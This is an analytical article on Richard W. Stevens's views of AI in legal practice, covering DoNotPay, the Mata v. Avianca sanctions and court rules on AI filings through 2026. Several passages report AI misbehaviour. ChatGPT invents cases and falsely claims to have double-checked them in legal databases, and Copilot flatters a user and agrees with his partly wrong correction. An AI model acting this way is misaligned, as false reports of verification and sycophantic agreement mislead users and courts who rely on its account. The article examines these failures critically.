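# Richard W. Stevens on generative AI in legal practice and the courts

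## Who is Richard W. Stevens, and which legal tasks does he think AI can do?

Richard W. Stevens is an American lawyer and author who writes about what artificial intelligence can and cannot do in law. He holds a computer science degree from the University of California, San Diego, and a law degree, with high honours, from the University of San Diego. He litigated civil and administrative cases in California and Washington, D.C., and specialised in appellate briefs and dispositive motions, which are requests that a judge end all or part of a case without a trial. He also taught legal research and writing at the George Washington University and George Mason University law schools. In 2023 he said he had worked in law for 33 years, and he is now retiring from practice.

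Stevens is a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. The Center is committed to human exceptionalism, the belief that human beings differ in kind from animals and machines.

Most of his work on AI and the courts appeared in Mind Matters, the Center's publication. He stated his main conclusion in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Hawaiʻi's Indefinite COVID Lockdown* (2022), he argued that software could not have interpreted a state emergency statute, because law takes understanding and machines have none. In January 2023 he wrote about a consumer app in *You've Got a Robot Lawyer in Your Pocket (Really?)*, and in April he argued in *AI in the Courtroom* (2023) that nobody could program a judge. That June he wrote *Lawyer Hammered for Using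 ChatGPT* (2023), on *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. His fullest account of what AI *can* do is a podcast interview from the same period, *Can Lawyer Robots Solve Complex Legal Cases*, hosted by Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor and the author of *Non-Computable You* (2022). Later Mind Matters articles discuss the errors of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and a deepfake video in which a dead man seemed to address a court.

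Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or video from patterns in its training data. In a second interview, *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism*, Marks pictures the training examples as points scattered thinly through a silo, which the system then fills with new items that resemble them. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a generative AI system that does this with text. Text that resembles the training examples can still be false. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that the system presents as fact.

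Hallucination matters more in law than in most fields because lawyers rely on precedent, which is an earlier court decision that a later court must follow or may find persuasive. Stevens describes legal research as searching for comparable cases so that a lawyer can tell the judge how other courts handled the problem and ask for the same result. That argument has no basis if the cited case does not exist.

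### Box-check cases

Stevens sorts cases with a test he put to Marks in the podcast. A case is simple, or a "box check", if someone can list all the possible answers in advance and an objective physical fact, such as a piece of paper or a photograph, shows which one is right. His example is driving without a licence. Once the court knows whether the driver has a licence, there is nothing left to argue about. A missing number plate or registration works the same way. There can be more than two answers, so long as the list is complete. Marks compared such a case to a shallow decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next, and Stevens agreed.

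He calls cases of this kind computable, meaning that someone can write software that carries out the next step. Plenty of legal work is algorithmic in the looser sense that people follow steps, as a doctor follows a checklist. Stevens told Marks that a court can decide some questions whose answers it can't compute, and gave an example from an Arizona case for which he had written a brief. According to a police report, a witness had seen a car cross the double yellow line and hit an oncoming trailer. Two years later the witness said that the police had written it down wrong and that the trailer had drifted. The courts treated this as a recantation, but Stevens thought they were mistaken.

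Computer scientists use the term "computable" more broadly than Stevens does, and the difference is important. They call a function computable if some algorithm computes it, whether or not anybody knows how to write that algorithm down. Stevens requires a programmer who can spell out the steps.

His best illustration is his own first trial. As a 21-year-old computer science student at San Diego, he parked at a one-hour meter and went to buy textbooks. The line was long, and he got back about two minutes late and found an officer writing a ticket. He asked her to take it back, since she hadn't yet put it on the car. She smiled, said okay and left. About three months later, he learned by letter that there was a warrant for his arrest for failing to appear in court.

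A friend pointed Stevens to the California Vehicle Code, under which, as he recalls it, a ticket was not valid unless the officer had affixed it to the vehicle. The officer testified that she had issued the ticket, but when Stevens questioned her, she remembered neither him nor his car. He then told his story under oath. At that time, judges had to apply the criminal standard of proof even to parking tickets, and the judge found a reasonable doubt and acquitted him.

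The rule was very plain, and the only possible answers were affixed or not affixed. No document or photograph showed which was true, so the judge had to decide whether to believe a student with a $10 fine at stake. Years later, Stevens won a second parking case in Alexandria, Virginia, on similar grounds. He testified that the chalk mark on his tyre was not where the officer usually put it, and again there was no photograph.

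These cases, then, are hard because evidence is missing. If the officer had photographed the windscreen, the San Diego ticket would have been a box-check case, even with the same statute and defendant. The test sorts cases by the available evidence rather than the complexity of the law, and a defendant may not know what evidence is available until the hearing.

Stevens has also used the San Diego trial to make nearly the opposite point. In his January 2023 article, he uses it to show that an app could go through the statute term by term and find the element that the prosecution can't prove. In the podcast, he uses it to show what an app would do badly. The two points are compatible because preparing a case is different from deciding it. Software could have found the rule about affixing the ticket, and might have suggested the two questions for the officer. It could not have testified for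 him, and it didn't need to decide whether he was telling the truth, because that was the judge's job.

### What a litigator does

In Stevens's example of a larger case, a family's pit bull bites a neighbour's child for the first time and without warning. He argues that a neural network can search every earlier dog-bite case and still not know whether someone provoked this dog, whether it was ill, or whether its owner acted unreasonably, recklessly or on purpose. Nor, in his view, would it know what sum makes up for pain, disfigurement or a long-term disability, beyond the medical bills. He contrasts this with reading X-rays, where the data are fixed and two patients can look nearly alike.

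The dog-bite example shows that past cases alone can't decide a new one, but it is weaker as an argument about machines in particular. A human lawyer who has read every dog-bite case also doesn't know what happened until someone interviews the neighbours. Earlier decisions do help establish the standard for the owner's conduct and show what sums courts have awarded.

Stevens begins his account of a litigator's job with interviewing. The lawyer listens to the client and reads the documents to work out what people meant and in what context. Next comes issue spotting, the search for legal doctrines that support a claim or a defence, during which the lawyer also considers how the other side will respond. The lawyer thinks about persuasion from early on, because one of Stevens's rules of litigation is that the side with the simplest story wins, even against a true but convoluted one. The lawyer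 then plans how to prove the case and looks for more evidence, good or bad. Any settlement talks require bargaining skill and an understanding of what stressed and angry people want. Cases that don't settle go to trial or arbitration, where the lawyer makes judgment calls on the spot.

Stevens told Marks that none of this was computable. That seems too sweeping, since he also thinks software can do some of it. As a junior lawyer in 1987, he searched about 100,000 pages of microfilm after a power plant explosion and found nothing. He says a computer could have done that search, and he would welcome software that goes beyond keyword search to pick out likely passages for a person to evaluate.

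He is nearly as positive about AI's use by people who represent themselves. An app could help a novice collect the right documents and pictures, point to the part of the statute that leaves room for an argument, and flag a claim that neither side has evidence for. His model is TurboTax, the American tax program that asks the user questions and puts each answer in the right place on the form. He would even let a machine apply the law where that only means checking boxes, though he thinks few cases are like that. He insists throughout that nobody assume the output is right. Even so, he concedes a lot to AI, because organising facts and spotting gaps is much of what he describes lawyers doing early in a case.

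### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

Stevens worked out many of these views in response to DoNotPay, a consumer service that Joshua Browder launched in 2015. Alice Hearing (2023) reported in *A.I. chatbot lawyer backs away from first court case defense* that the service began with templates for tasks such as cancelling subscriptions and disputing credit reports. By January 2023, DoNotPay was promising users on its website that they could "sue anyone at the press of a button".

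Stevens thought the DoNotPay app might well help with parking tickets. But he doubted it could offer anything better than the briefs he had written for the trial court, the appellate court and the state supreme court in a suit against the governor of Hawaii over the state's COVID lockdown. He also rejected Browder's claim that legal work is "all about language", and pointed out that paralegals with computers had already made routine documents much cheaper. He mentioned the laws against false advertising and suggested that the company "ought to analyze its own potential liability".

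Browder, meanwhile, wanted to build a bot that would listen to a hearing through a defendant's AirPods and tell the defendant what to say "with GPT-3 and LLMs", as he put it in a tweet that Goforth quoted in *'World's first robot lawyer'*. GPT-3 was one of OpenAI's large language models (LLMs). He planned to use the bot first in a speeding case on 22 February 2023, which might have tested Stevens's doubts, but he called it off on 25 January, saying that state bar prosecutors had threatened him with six months in jail. Court rules might have stopped him anyway, because the system had to record the hearing. Federal courts forbid such recording and state courts often do, according to the NPR story *A robot was scheduled to argue in court*, carried by Michigan Public.

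On 25 September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024) announced its case against DoNotPay as one of five actions over deceptive AI claims. The final FTC order, dated 14 January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from advertising that its service performs like a human lawyer without good evidence. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

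Those allegations help clarify how DoNotPay worked, a question Stevens may have settled too quickly. He told Marks that he had looked it up and that it was a decision tree. In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC listed other components, including a natural language processing model, chatbot software and a connection to ChatGPT. Yet the features it described were cruder than a good decision tree. A user who wanted to sue for assault typed a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot then asked for further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about personal details whatever the user wrote. The service then produced a half-page demand letter.

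Stevens was therefore roughly right about how the product behaved and wrong, or at least incomplete, about the technology behind it. His description doesn't fit the courtroom bot at all, since a language model generates its answer in response to whatever is said. The FTC complained that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software could do legal work and had hired no lawyers to check the results. It did not find that software can't do such work. The complaint therefore supports Stevens's suspicion of the advertising but neither supports nor undermines his box-check test.

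### Is the box-check test still a real limit?

The first half of the test, a complete list of possible answers, comes from how programmers used to build software. Stevens told Marks that whoever writes a program has to know every possible path through it, or something will go wrong. That is true of a decision tree, but a defendant can type the whole story of the bookshop and the meter into a language model, in any order, and ask which facts matter under the vehicle code. Stevens did something similar when he made up a case for ChatGPT and kept adding facts. It went back and forth, at one point replying that he didn't have enough evidence. He offered this as a sign of how odd it is to try to persuade a chatbot, but it also shows software taking in facts that nobody had categorized beforehand.

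The second half, the objective physical fact, is more convincing. No model can tell from a transcript whether an officer put a ticket on a windscreen, but the judge in San Diego couldn't tell either. He fell back on the burden of proof, which largely decided the case because the officer remembered nothing and the defendant swore to a clear account. In the interview, Marks raised a related difficulty by citing *Talking to Strangers*, which describes judges who trusted themselves to read a defendant's character face to face but were bad at it. Stevens answered that the legal system depends on people's basic honesty. That is true, but it doesn't show that a judge can tell who is being honest. Stevens has separate arguments against letting a machine judge at all.

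The test is still a sound guide to which cases software can settle without anyone weighing testimony, but it is out of date as a guide to where software can help. Stevens's own list of acceptable uses already goes beyond it. In *How To Harness AI for Justice* (2025), a law professor, a law librarian and a judge expect generative AI to let people without lawyers handle some legal problems themselves, but they also warn of extraordinary risks.

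One of those risks is new with language models. Given a case its designers didn't foresee, a language model may produce a fluent argument supported by a precedent that isn't real. A decision tree in the same position gives a useless answer, as DoNotPay's chatbot did, and the user can usually tell. A person with no lawyer would struggle to notice a fake precedent, since even the lawyers in *Mata* failed to.

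## What does Stevens say went wrong in Mata v. Avianca?

Stevens blamed the *Mata* affair on bad lawyering as much as on ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz of the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman did the research and writing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Stevens published his article after the court hearing in June 2023 but before the judge ruled.

### From the serving cart to the sanctions

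Roberto Mata alleged that an Avianca employee hit his left knee with a metal serving cart during a flight from El Salvador to New York on 27 August 2019. He sued in a New York state court in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which automatically froze lawsuits against it. The two sides agreed to drop the first suit, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February 2022. Avianca then moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan. Schwartz explained in *Affidavit* (2023) that he couldn't practise there, so LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing all the legal work.

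In January 2023, Avianca asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss the claim as too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata's second suit came about two years and five months after the flight. His lawyers answered that New York's three-year limit applied, and that in any case the bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the two-year period.

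Schwartz needed precedents for tolling. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a "super search engine". As Castel recounted in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy tolled the limit, and it produced an argument that cited no cases. When he asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. Every research prompt that Castel quoted asked for help with only one side of the question, the side that lost. According to LexPlug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a case summary, Castel later held that nothing, including a bankruptcy, tolls the two-year limit.

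LoDuca signed the result, *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), and filed it on 1 March. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the filing.

Castel could not find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the copies, got partial texts and attached them to a new affidavit, which LoDuca swore to on 25 April. The affidavit attributed the texts to an unnamed "online database". In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), the software developer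 Simon Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots with ChatGPT's down-arrow button still visible.

On 4 May Castel told LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions. On 25 May the lawyers first admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the cases, six of which turned out to be invented. Castel questioned both men under oath on 8 June. Two weeks later he held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a single $5,000 penalty. He also made the lawyers write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion.

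### Looking up a case that doesn't exist

Stevens, who used to teach legal writing, first complains that the brief contained almost no pinpoint citations, which are references to the exact page of a decision that supports a point. He argued in Mind Matters that if the lawyers had looked for those pages, they would have discovered that the decisions did not exist.

Stevens uses the example of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), the main support for the tolling argument. Anyone with access to a law library can check each part of that citation.

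| Part | Meaning | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.* | The two parties | No party named Varghese in that court since at least 2010 |
| 925 | Volume number | A real volume |
| F.3d | *Federal Reporter*, third series, which prints federal appeals court decisions | A real series |
| 1339 | Page on which the decision begins | A page in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins on page 1291 |
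| 11th Cir. | The court, here the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit | *J.D. v. Azar* comes from the D.C. Circuit |
| 2019 | Year of the decision | *J.D. v. Azar* is also from 2019 |

The ABA Journal's *DC Circuit rules against blanket ban on abortions for unaccompanied immigrant teens* reports that *J.D. v. Azar* concerned a government ban on abortions for unaccompanied immigrant minors in federal custody. The case has nothing to do with airlines. A lawyer citing that page would write 925 F.3d 1291, 1339 (D.C. Cir. 2019), where 1291 is the first page and 1339 is the pinpoint. The invented citation has the right form and a year that fits the volume, so nobody could tell it was false without looking it up.

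The text that ChatGPT supplied for *Varghese* was easier to recognize as fake. Castel asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit about its docket number, the court's file number for a case, and the clerk replied that the number belonged to a different case, as Castel reported in *Order to Show Cause* (2023). Castel also called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by an Anish Varghese, whom the airline had bumped from an overbooked flight.

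Stevens was right that the lawyers' own citations had no pinpoint page numbers, but the passages they quoted from the invented decisions had several. One passage cites page 1254 of *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* and another cites pages 371–72 of *Miller v. United Airlines*, and neither decision exists. ChatGPT could evidently invent page numbers as easily as cases, so a page number in a brief is evidence of care only if someone opened the page.

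Schwartz told Castel that he had searched for the full *Varghese* decision and couldn't find it. His testimony left it unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April affidavit, but either way he then presented the case to the court. He thought the decision might be unpublished, or that "access is difficult to get". Stevens assumed that a lawyer who couldn't find a case would realise that it didn't exist.

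### The other mistakes

Stevens also thought it a glaring error for the brief to rely on a Ninth Circuit case for a simple point of law. Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit. New York is in the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal trial courts there, while a decision of the Ninth Circuit, in the West, can at most persuade them. The brief's only Ninth Circuit case is *Doe v. United States*, which the lawyers cited on how generously a judge should read a complaint.

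The citation to *Doe*, which Stevens picked out as careless, was one of the best in the brief. A Second Circuit case would have been better, but *Doe* was at least real. Castel found that only two of the existing authorities in the brief gave any support to the points the lawyers cited them for. These were the Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* and, in part, *Doe*.

Stevens's point about Avianca's warning is much better supported. The airline's lawyers had told the other side in writing that they could not find the cases, which gave Schwartz and LoDuca a chance to fix the problem. Castel gave this even more weight than Stevens did. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or after his April orders.

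Stevens also stressed that the false material was sworn. He corrected the *New York Times*, which had called the document a motion, by pointing out that it was a declaration under oath, so "the lawyer swore to the truth of ChatGPT lies". The document does end with a declaration under penalty of perjury, but it did not need one. The court's local rules require legal authorities to go in a memorandum of law, which lawyers don't swear to. The sworn "affirmation" is a form from New York's state courts, where Schwartz had spent his whole career. Using it in federal court was a beginner's mistake that Stevens could have added to his list.

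The lawyer who swore to the brief, however, was not the one who had used ChatGPT. Stevens mostly writes of "the plaintiff's lawyer", a single person who prepares the brief, swears to it, questions the chatbot and regrets it all. Both lawyers' names were public by then, and Neumeister (2023) used them in an Associated Press report on the hearing. Merging the two men hides what LoDuca, who swore to the brief, did wrong. He took no part in the research, but he vouched for authorities that he had never read. He would have been just as much at fault if a junior colleague had made up the cases, so a firm that banned chatbots could still have the same problem.

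### Why asking ChatGPT checked nothing

Schwartz gave the court screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The answer was yes. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT produced an apology for any earlier confusion and a statement that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two best-known legal databases. It gave a similar assurance about the other cases.

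ChatGPT had not double-checked anything, and Willison pointed out that it had no means of doing so. It generated a likely continuation of the conversation, and people who are asked whether they are sure often reply that they have checked. The reassurance therefore came from the same process as the citation, and Schwartz could have received it whether or not the case existed. Looking for the case in volume 925 would have tested the citation. The legal commentator David Lat, in *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, likewise told lawyers to verify ChatGPT's output with sources other than ChatGPT. Even if a chatbot can search a legal database, the lawyer still needs to read the decision it retrieves.

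Stevens wrote that ChatGPT had "lied" about the databases. That is an odd word coming from him, since he holds that machines understand nothing, and a liar has to believe that the statement is false. Schwartz put it better when he told the court that ChatGPT had been answering "without regard for the truth".

That remark also casts doubt on Stevens's account, in which "the lawyer believed ChatGPT". In May, Schwartz had implied that these answers misled him. In his declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked the questions only after the order of 4 May, when he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real. If so, the exchange can't have fooled him, and the court already had both the brief and the copies. Stevens quoted another passage from the same declaration but didn't mention the change in Schwartz's story, which Castel counted against Schwartz.

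### Carelessness or bad faith?

Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe it has a legal and factual basis. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, it would have needed to show only that the lawyers had acted unreasonably, though the lawyers would first have had 21 days to withdraw the filing. But Judge Castel raised the matter himself, and the Second Circuit requires a judge who does so to find subjective bad faith. Most of what Stevens described was carelessness, which does not meet that standard.

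Castel found that LoDuca and Schwartz had each acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing in March, had sworn to the April affidavit with no basis, and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz knew he couldn't find *Varghese* and didn't disclose it. He had also claimed that ChatGPT merely "supplemented" his research, when it was the only source of his substantive arguments. Castel called Schwartz's conduct conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it.

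Lat had thought in May that the two men were "boneheads" who didn't mean to mislead anyone. Willison was more suspicious. He tried to make ChatGPT expand the *Varghese* citation into a full case and found it surprisingly hard to do without getting obvious warnings. He wondered whether the April copies were a deliberate cover-up, though he acknowledged that the software might have changed since March. Castel's findings fall between those views. Castel also believed that the lawyers' remorse was sincere and that they were unlikely to do it again, which helps explain the small penalty.

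Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, provided that lawyers check what they file. Stevens, by contrast, wanted society to view AI systems with suspicion, and worried most about government agencies that might rely on AI research out of public sight. *Mata* gives that worry some indirect support. The invented cases lasted only two weeks because Avianca's lawyers had a strong reason to look them up, and an internal agency report may not have a reader with a similar reason to check it.

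### Did the court block access to the records?

Stevens ended his account of the court file by reporting that on 10 June, two days after the hearing, a search for the case documents in "the official court online database" returned a "404" error. He wrote that the reason was unknown, but he also called the error an "official attempt to deny transparency".

A more ordinary explanation is a planned outage. The Southern District of New York's *SDNY ECF Service Interruption Notice* (2023), dated 5 June, announced that the court's electronic filing system would be down for all users from the afternoon of Friday 9 June until the evening of Sunday 11 June, for an upgrade. During that time nobody would be able to view documents there or through PACER, the federal courts' public access service. Stevens doesn't name the database, but 10 June fell within the planned outage.

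A web server returns a 404 code when it can't find what a user requested. The code doesn't show whether the page is gone temporarily or permanently, and a mistyped address is a common cause, according to MDN's *404 Not Found*, a reference page for web developers. Some servers also return a 404 to hide a page's existence, as http.dev's *404 Not Found* notes, so a 404 doesn't rule out concealment. But when a court has sealed a case (closed it to the public), a PACER search usually brings up a message to that effect, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Sealed Cases in Federal Courts* (2009).

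Castel mentioned no sealing order in his sanctions opinion, and there is none among the filings, from the complaint to the lawyers' declarations, that Law360 republished with its report on the sanctions. Only the complete docket sheet could rule one out, but Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* page shows that reporters had copies of the lawyers' apology letters on 5 July, the day the lawyers sent them. The planned outage is a far more likely cause of the error than a sealing order. When Schwartz could not find a case, he guessed that access to it was restricted, and Stevens made much the same guess about the case file.

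## Do court rules on disclosing AI use answer Stevens's concerns?

Stevens's warnings after *Mata* went well beyond unchecked citations. In the same Mind Matters article, he wrote that nobody could yet detect hallucinations reliably without repeating the research or verifying it in some other way. He also thought that AI-written text might pass unnoticed, and that government agencies might act on AI research the public never sees. Many courts now have rules about AI in filings, and judges issued the first within days of the news about *Mata*. Stevens does not appear to have commented publicly on such rules.

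### The GPTZero and Copilot episodes

To show how easily AI text escapes notice, Stevens pasted Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT about *Varghese* into GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. GPTZero rated it "likely to be written entirely by a human." That was wrong, but it is only one result, and the sample was poorly suited to the test. The exchange, as Stevens printed it, has about 110 words, of which Schwartz typed 16, and many of the rest are party names and citation numbers. Grossman, Grimm and Brown explain in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023) that detectors often look for wording that is more predictable than people's usually is. A short, mixed text gives them little wording to analyze.

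Stevens's conclusion was sounder than his test. Grossman, Grimm and Brown describe a detector that wrongly flagged work by students who weren't native English speakers. They add that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 for inaccuracy, though they confuse it with GPTZero, another company's product. Even a perfect detector would not have helped Schwartz, because it would have shown who wrote the answers, which he already knew, but not whether *Varghese* was real.

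Two years later, Stevens had a more revealing experience with Microsoft's Copilot, which he recounts in Mind Matters' *Students Beware* (2025). He asked it about the American origins of jury nullification, in which a jury acquits a defendant because it thinks the law unjust. Copilot gave a mostly good answer but cited the Fugitive Slave Act as an example from the Founding Era. Stevens objected that the Act dated from 1850. Copilot's reply began "Excellent catch, Richard" and agreed with him. Stevens discovered that there was also a Fugitive Slave Act of 1793 only when he looked for sources to link to in his article. Copilot had never mentioned it in a conversation of more than 5,200 words.

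Stevens had complained that his correction to Copilot wouldn't reach other users. Copilot's stated reason was that a user's correction might be wrong, and this one partly was. If the system had adopted it, other users would have received his mistake too. Stevens still thought the example was bad, because neither act gave an alleged fugitive a jury trial. People prosecuted for helping fugitives did get juries, but the well-known acquittals came in the 1850s. A chatbot's agreement with an objection is no better a check than its claim to have double-checked. Stevens advised students to ask for sources and read them, which is close to what courts now require of lawyers.

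### Certification and disclosure

Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, issued the first of the new rules on 30 May 2023. It was a standing order, a rule that a judge sets for all cases, or all cases of a kind, in that judge's court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, this certification rule required lawyers to attest either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted, using print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr would strike the filings of anyone who didn't provide a certificate. His reasons were that these systems "make stuff up" and that, unlike lawyers, they have sworn no oath to the law or to a client.

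On 8 June, the day Castel questioned Schwartz and LoDuca, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago adopted a disclosure rule instead. Anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting had to say so in the filing, name the tool and explain how they had used it. Fuentes added that he would still treat a Rule 11 signature as a statement that the filer had read every cited authority.

Starr wanted an assurance that somebody had checked the text, while Fuentes also wanted to know where it came from. If the March brief had disclosed the use of AI, Castel and Avianca would have known then what they learned in late May. To certify honestly that the text had been checked, someone would have had to look in volume 925 before the brief was filed. Starr's order covered only language that AI had drafted, however, so a lawyer who took a citation from ChatGPT and wrote the surrounding sentence himself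 could argue that it didn't apply. Either rule would at least have given LoDuca a reason to ask Schwartz how he had found the cases.

### Does Rule 11 already cover the problem?

Grossman, Grimm and Brown think Rule 11 is enough. Grimm is a retired federal judge, and the other two are professors at a computer science school. The rule already binds everyone who signs a civil filing, including people without lawyers, and anyone who copies cases from a chatbot without looking them up has plainly not made the reasonable inquiry it requires. The three authors question what a judge's standing order would add if the prospect of sanctions doesn't deter such a person.

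Grossman, Grimm and Brown also found the early orders confusing. Judge Michael Baylson's order, in Pennsylvania, covered every kind of artificial intelligence. Judge Stephen Vaden, of the Court of International Trade, wanted filers to identify the passages that AI had drafted and to certify that no confidential information had leaked. It was unclear whether a lawyer would have to report using Grammarly. They feared that lawyers would avoid useful tools rather than risk a mistake, and that lawyers might have to reveal how they prepared a case.

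The best reply is that people can't tell from a general duty what they need to check. Schwartz knew that lawyers must not cite false authorities, but he said he didn't know that ChatGPT could invent them. He would have learned this from a standing order about ChatGPT. Grossman, Grimm and Brown accept part of this reply. They see no harm in a judge's warning about AI, and they would let courts require disclosure from people who represent themselves.

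Warnings have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. Martinson (2025), in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, reported that fake citations were still appearing even though dozens of federal judges had issued orders. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, adds that training courses and formal ethics opinions hadn't stopped lawyers either. But AI use was spreading quickly over the same period, so there might have been more fake citations without the orders. Comparing similar courts with and without an order would give much better evidence.

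In November 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sought public comment on a proposed certification rule. Filers would have to certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including citations and legal analysis. The published comments criticised the proposal for different reasons (Fifth Circuit, 2024). Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, compared AI rules to pet rocks. Andrew Gould, an appellate lawyer in Houston, worried that judges would read his briefs more sceptically if he disclosed using AI, however careful he had been.

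Carolyn Elefant, another lawyer, couldn't work out whether her research service used AI. She also pointed out that fake citations are older than chatbots. A 1972 Supreme Court opinion quotes an account of a prisoner who cited invented cases such as *Aesop v. Fables* and wrote eloquent decisions for them, which other prisoners then began to cite.

Gary Sasso, the head of the law firm Carlton Fields, thought the proposal was far too weak. He wrote that it would let ChatGPT write a brief and a first-year lawyer confirm that the cases existed, without anyone looking for authorities the brief had left out.

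In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt any special rule "at this time" and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. The court also did not adopt a suggestion from Grossman and Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, to remove AI from the proposed rule and have every filer certify that the citations and legal analysis had been reviewed.

### The rules in late 2026

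Several courts have since moved in the direction Grossman and Rodriguez suggested. On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit in Denver posted a rule requiring lawyers and people without lawyers to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. The court will be able to respond to violations from the start of 2027 by striking a document, treating an issue as waived, dismissing an appeal or imposing a fine, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. Connecticut's judges followed in June with a rule for AI-generated material that covers evidence as well as citations, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification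 Of AI Output In Filings*.

Courts have been more divided on requiring disclosure. Fuentes later withdrew his order, and the Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, in effect since January 2025, opposes requiring disclosure in pleadings. In New York, National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) described requirements that varied from judge to judge. Under the state courts' October 2026 guide, lawyers needn't disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

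By contrast, judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring disclosure of AI use that month after a prosecutor used AI in a murder case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court filings* (2026).

Under a California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a lawyer responsible for a filing must personally verify every citation in it, whatever its source, and lawyers must also tell the court when they have used generative AI. The law doesn't specify how much AI use triggers the duty to disclose or what form the disclosure should take, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *California's New AI Law* (2026). This leaves the same uncertainty about tools such as Grammarly. The citation rule avoids that problem because it applies whether or not the lawyer used AI.

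Couloumbis (2026) reports in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is still considering a verification rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's wider attempt to write AI rules has stalled, partly over how to define AI.

### Are the errors becoming rarer?

The usual source for counts is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put the total at 719 in January. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, put it at 2,184 by 12 October, including 1,492 American cases. People without lawyers accounted for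 885 of these, and lawyers were involved in 587.

Yet Henderson reports Charlotin's finding that such cases have fallen worldwide this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. That is hard to reconcile with Vaquill's tally of American cases involving lawyers, which went from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 by October 2026. Both could be right if the fall is recent or has happened mostly in other countries. Either way, the database counts only the errors that courts noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, so Stevens's worry about undetected AI text remains.

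Products made for lawyers also produce errors, even though they retrieve real legal documents before composing an answer. UNC Law Library cites error rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who put about 200 legal questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products in 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so the rates cover much more than invented cases. The tools they tested are also now two years old. Still, in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains with tools from "trusted legal technology providers."

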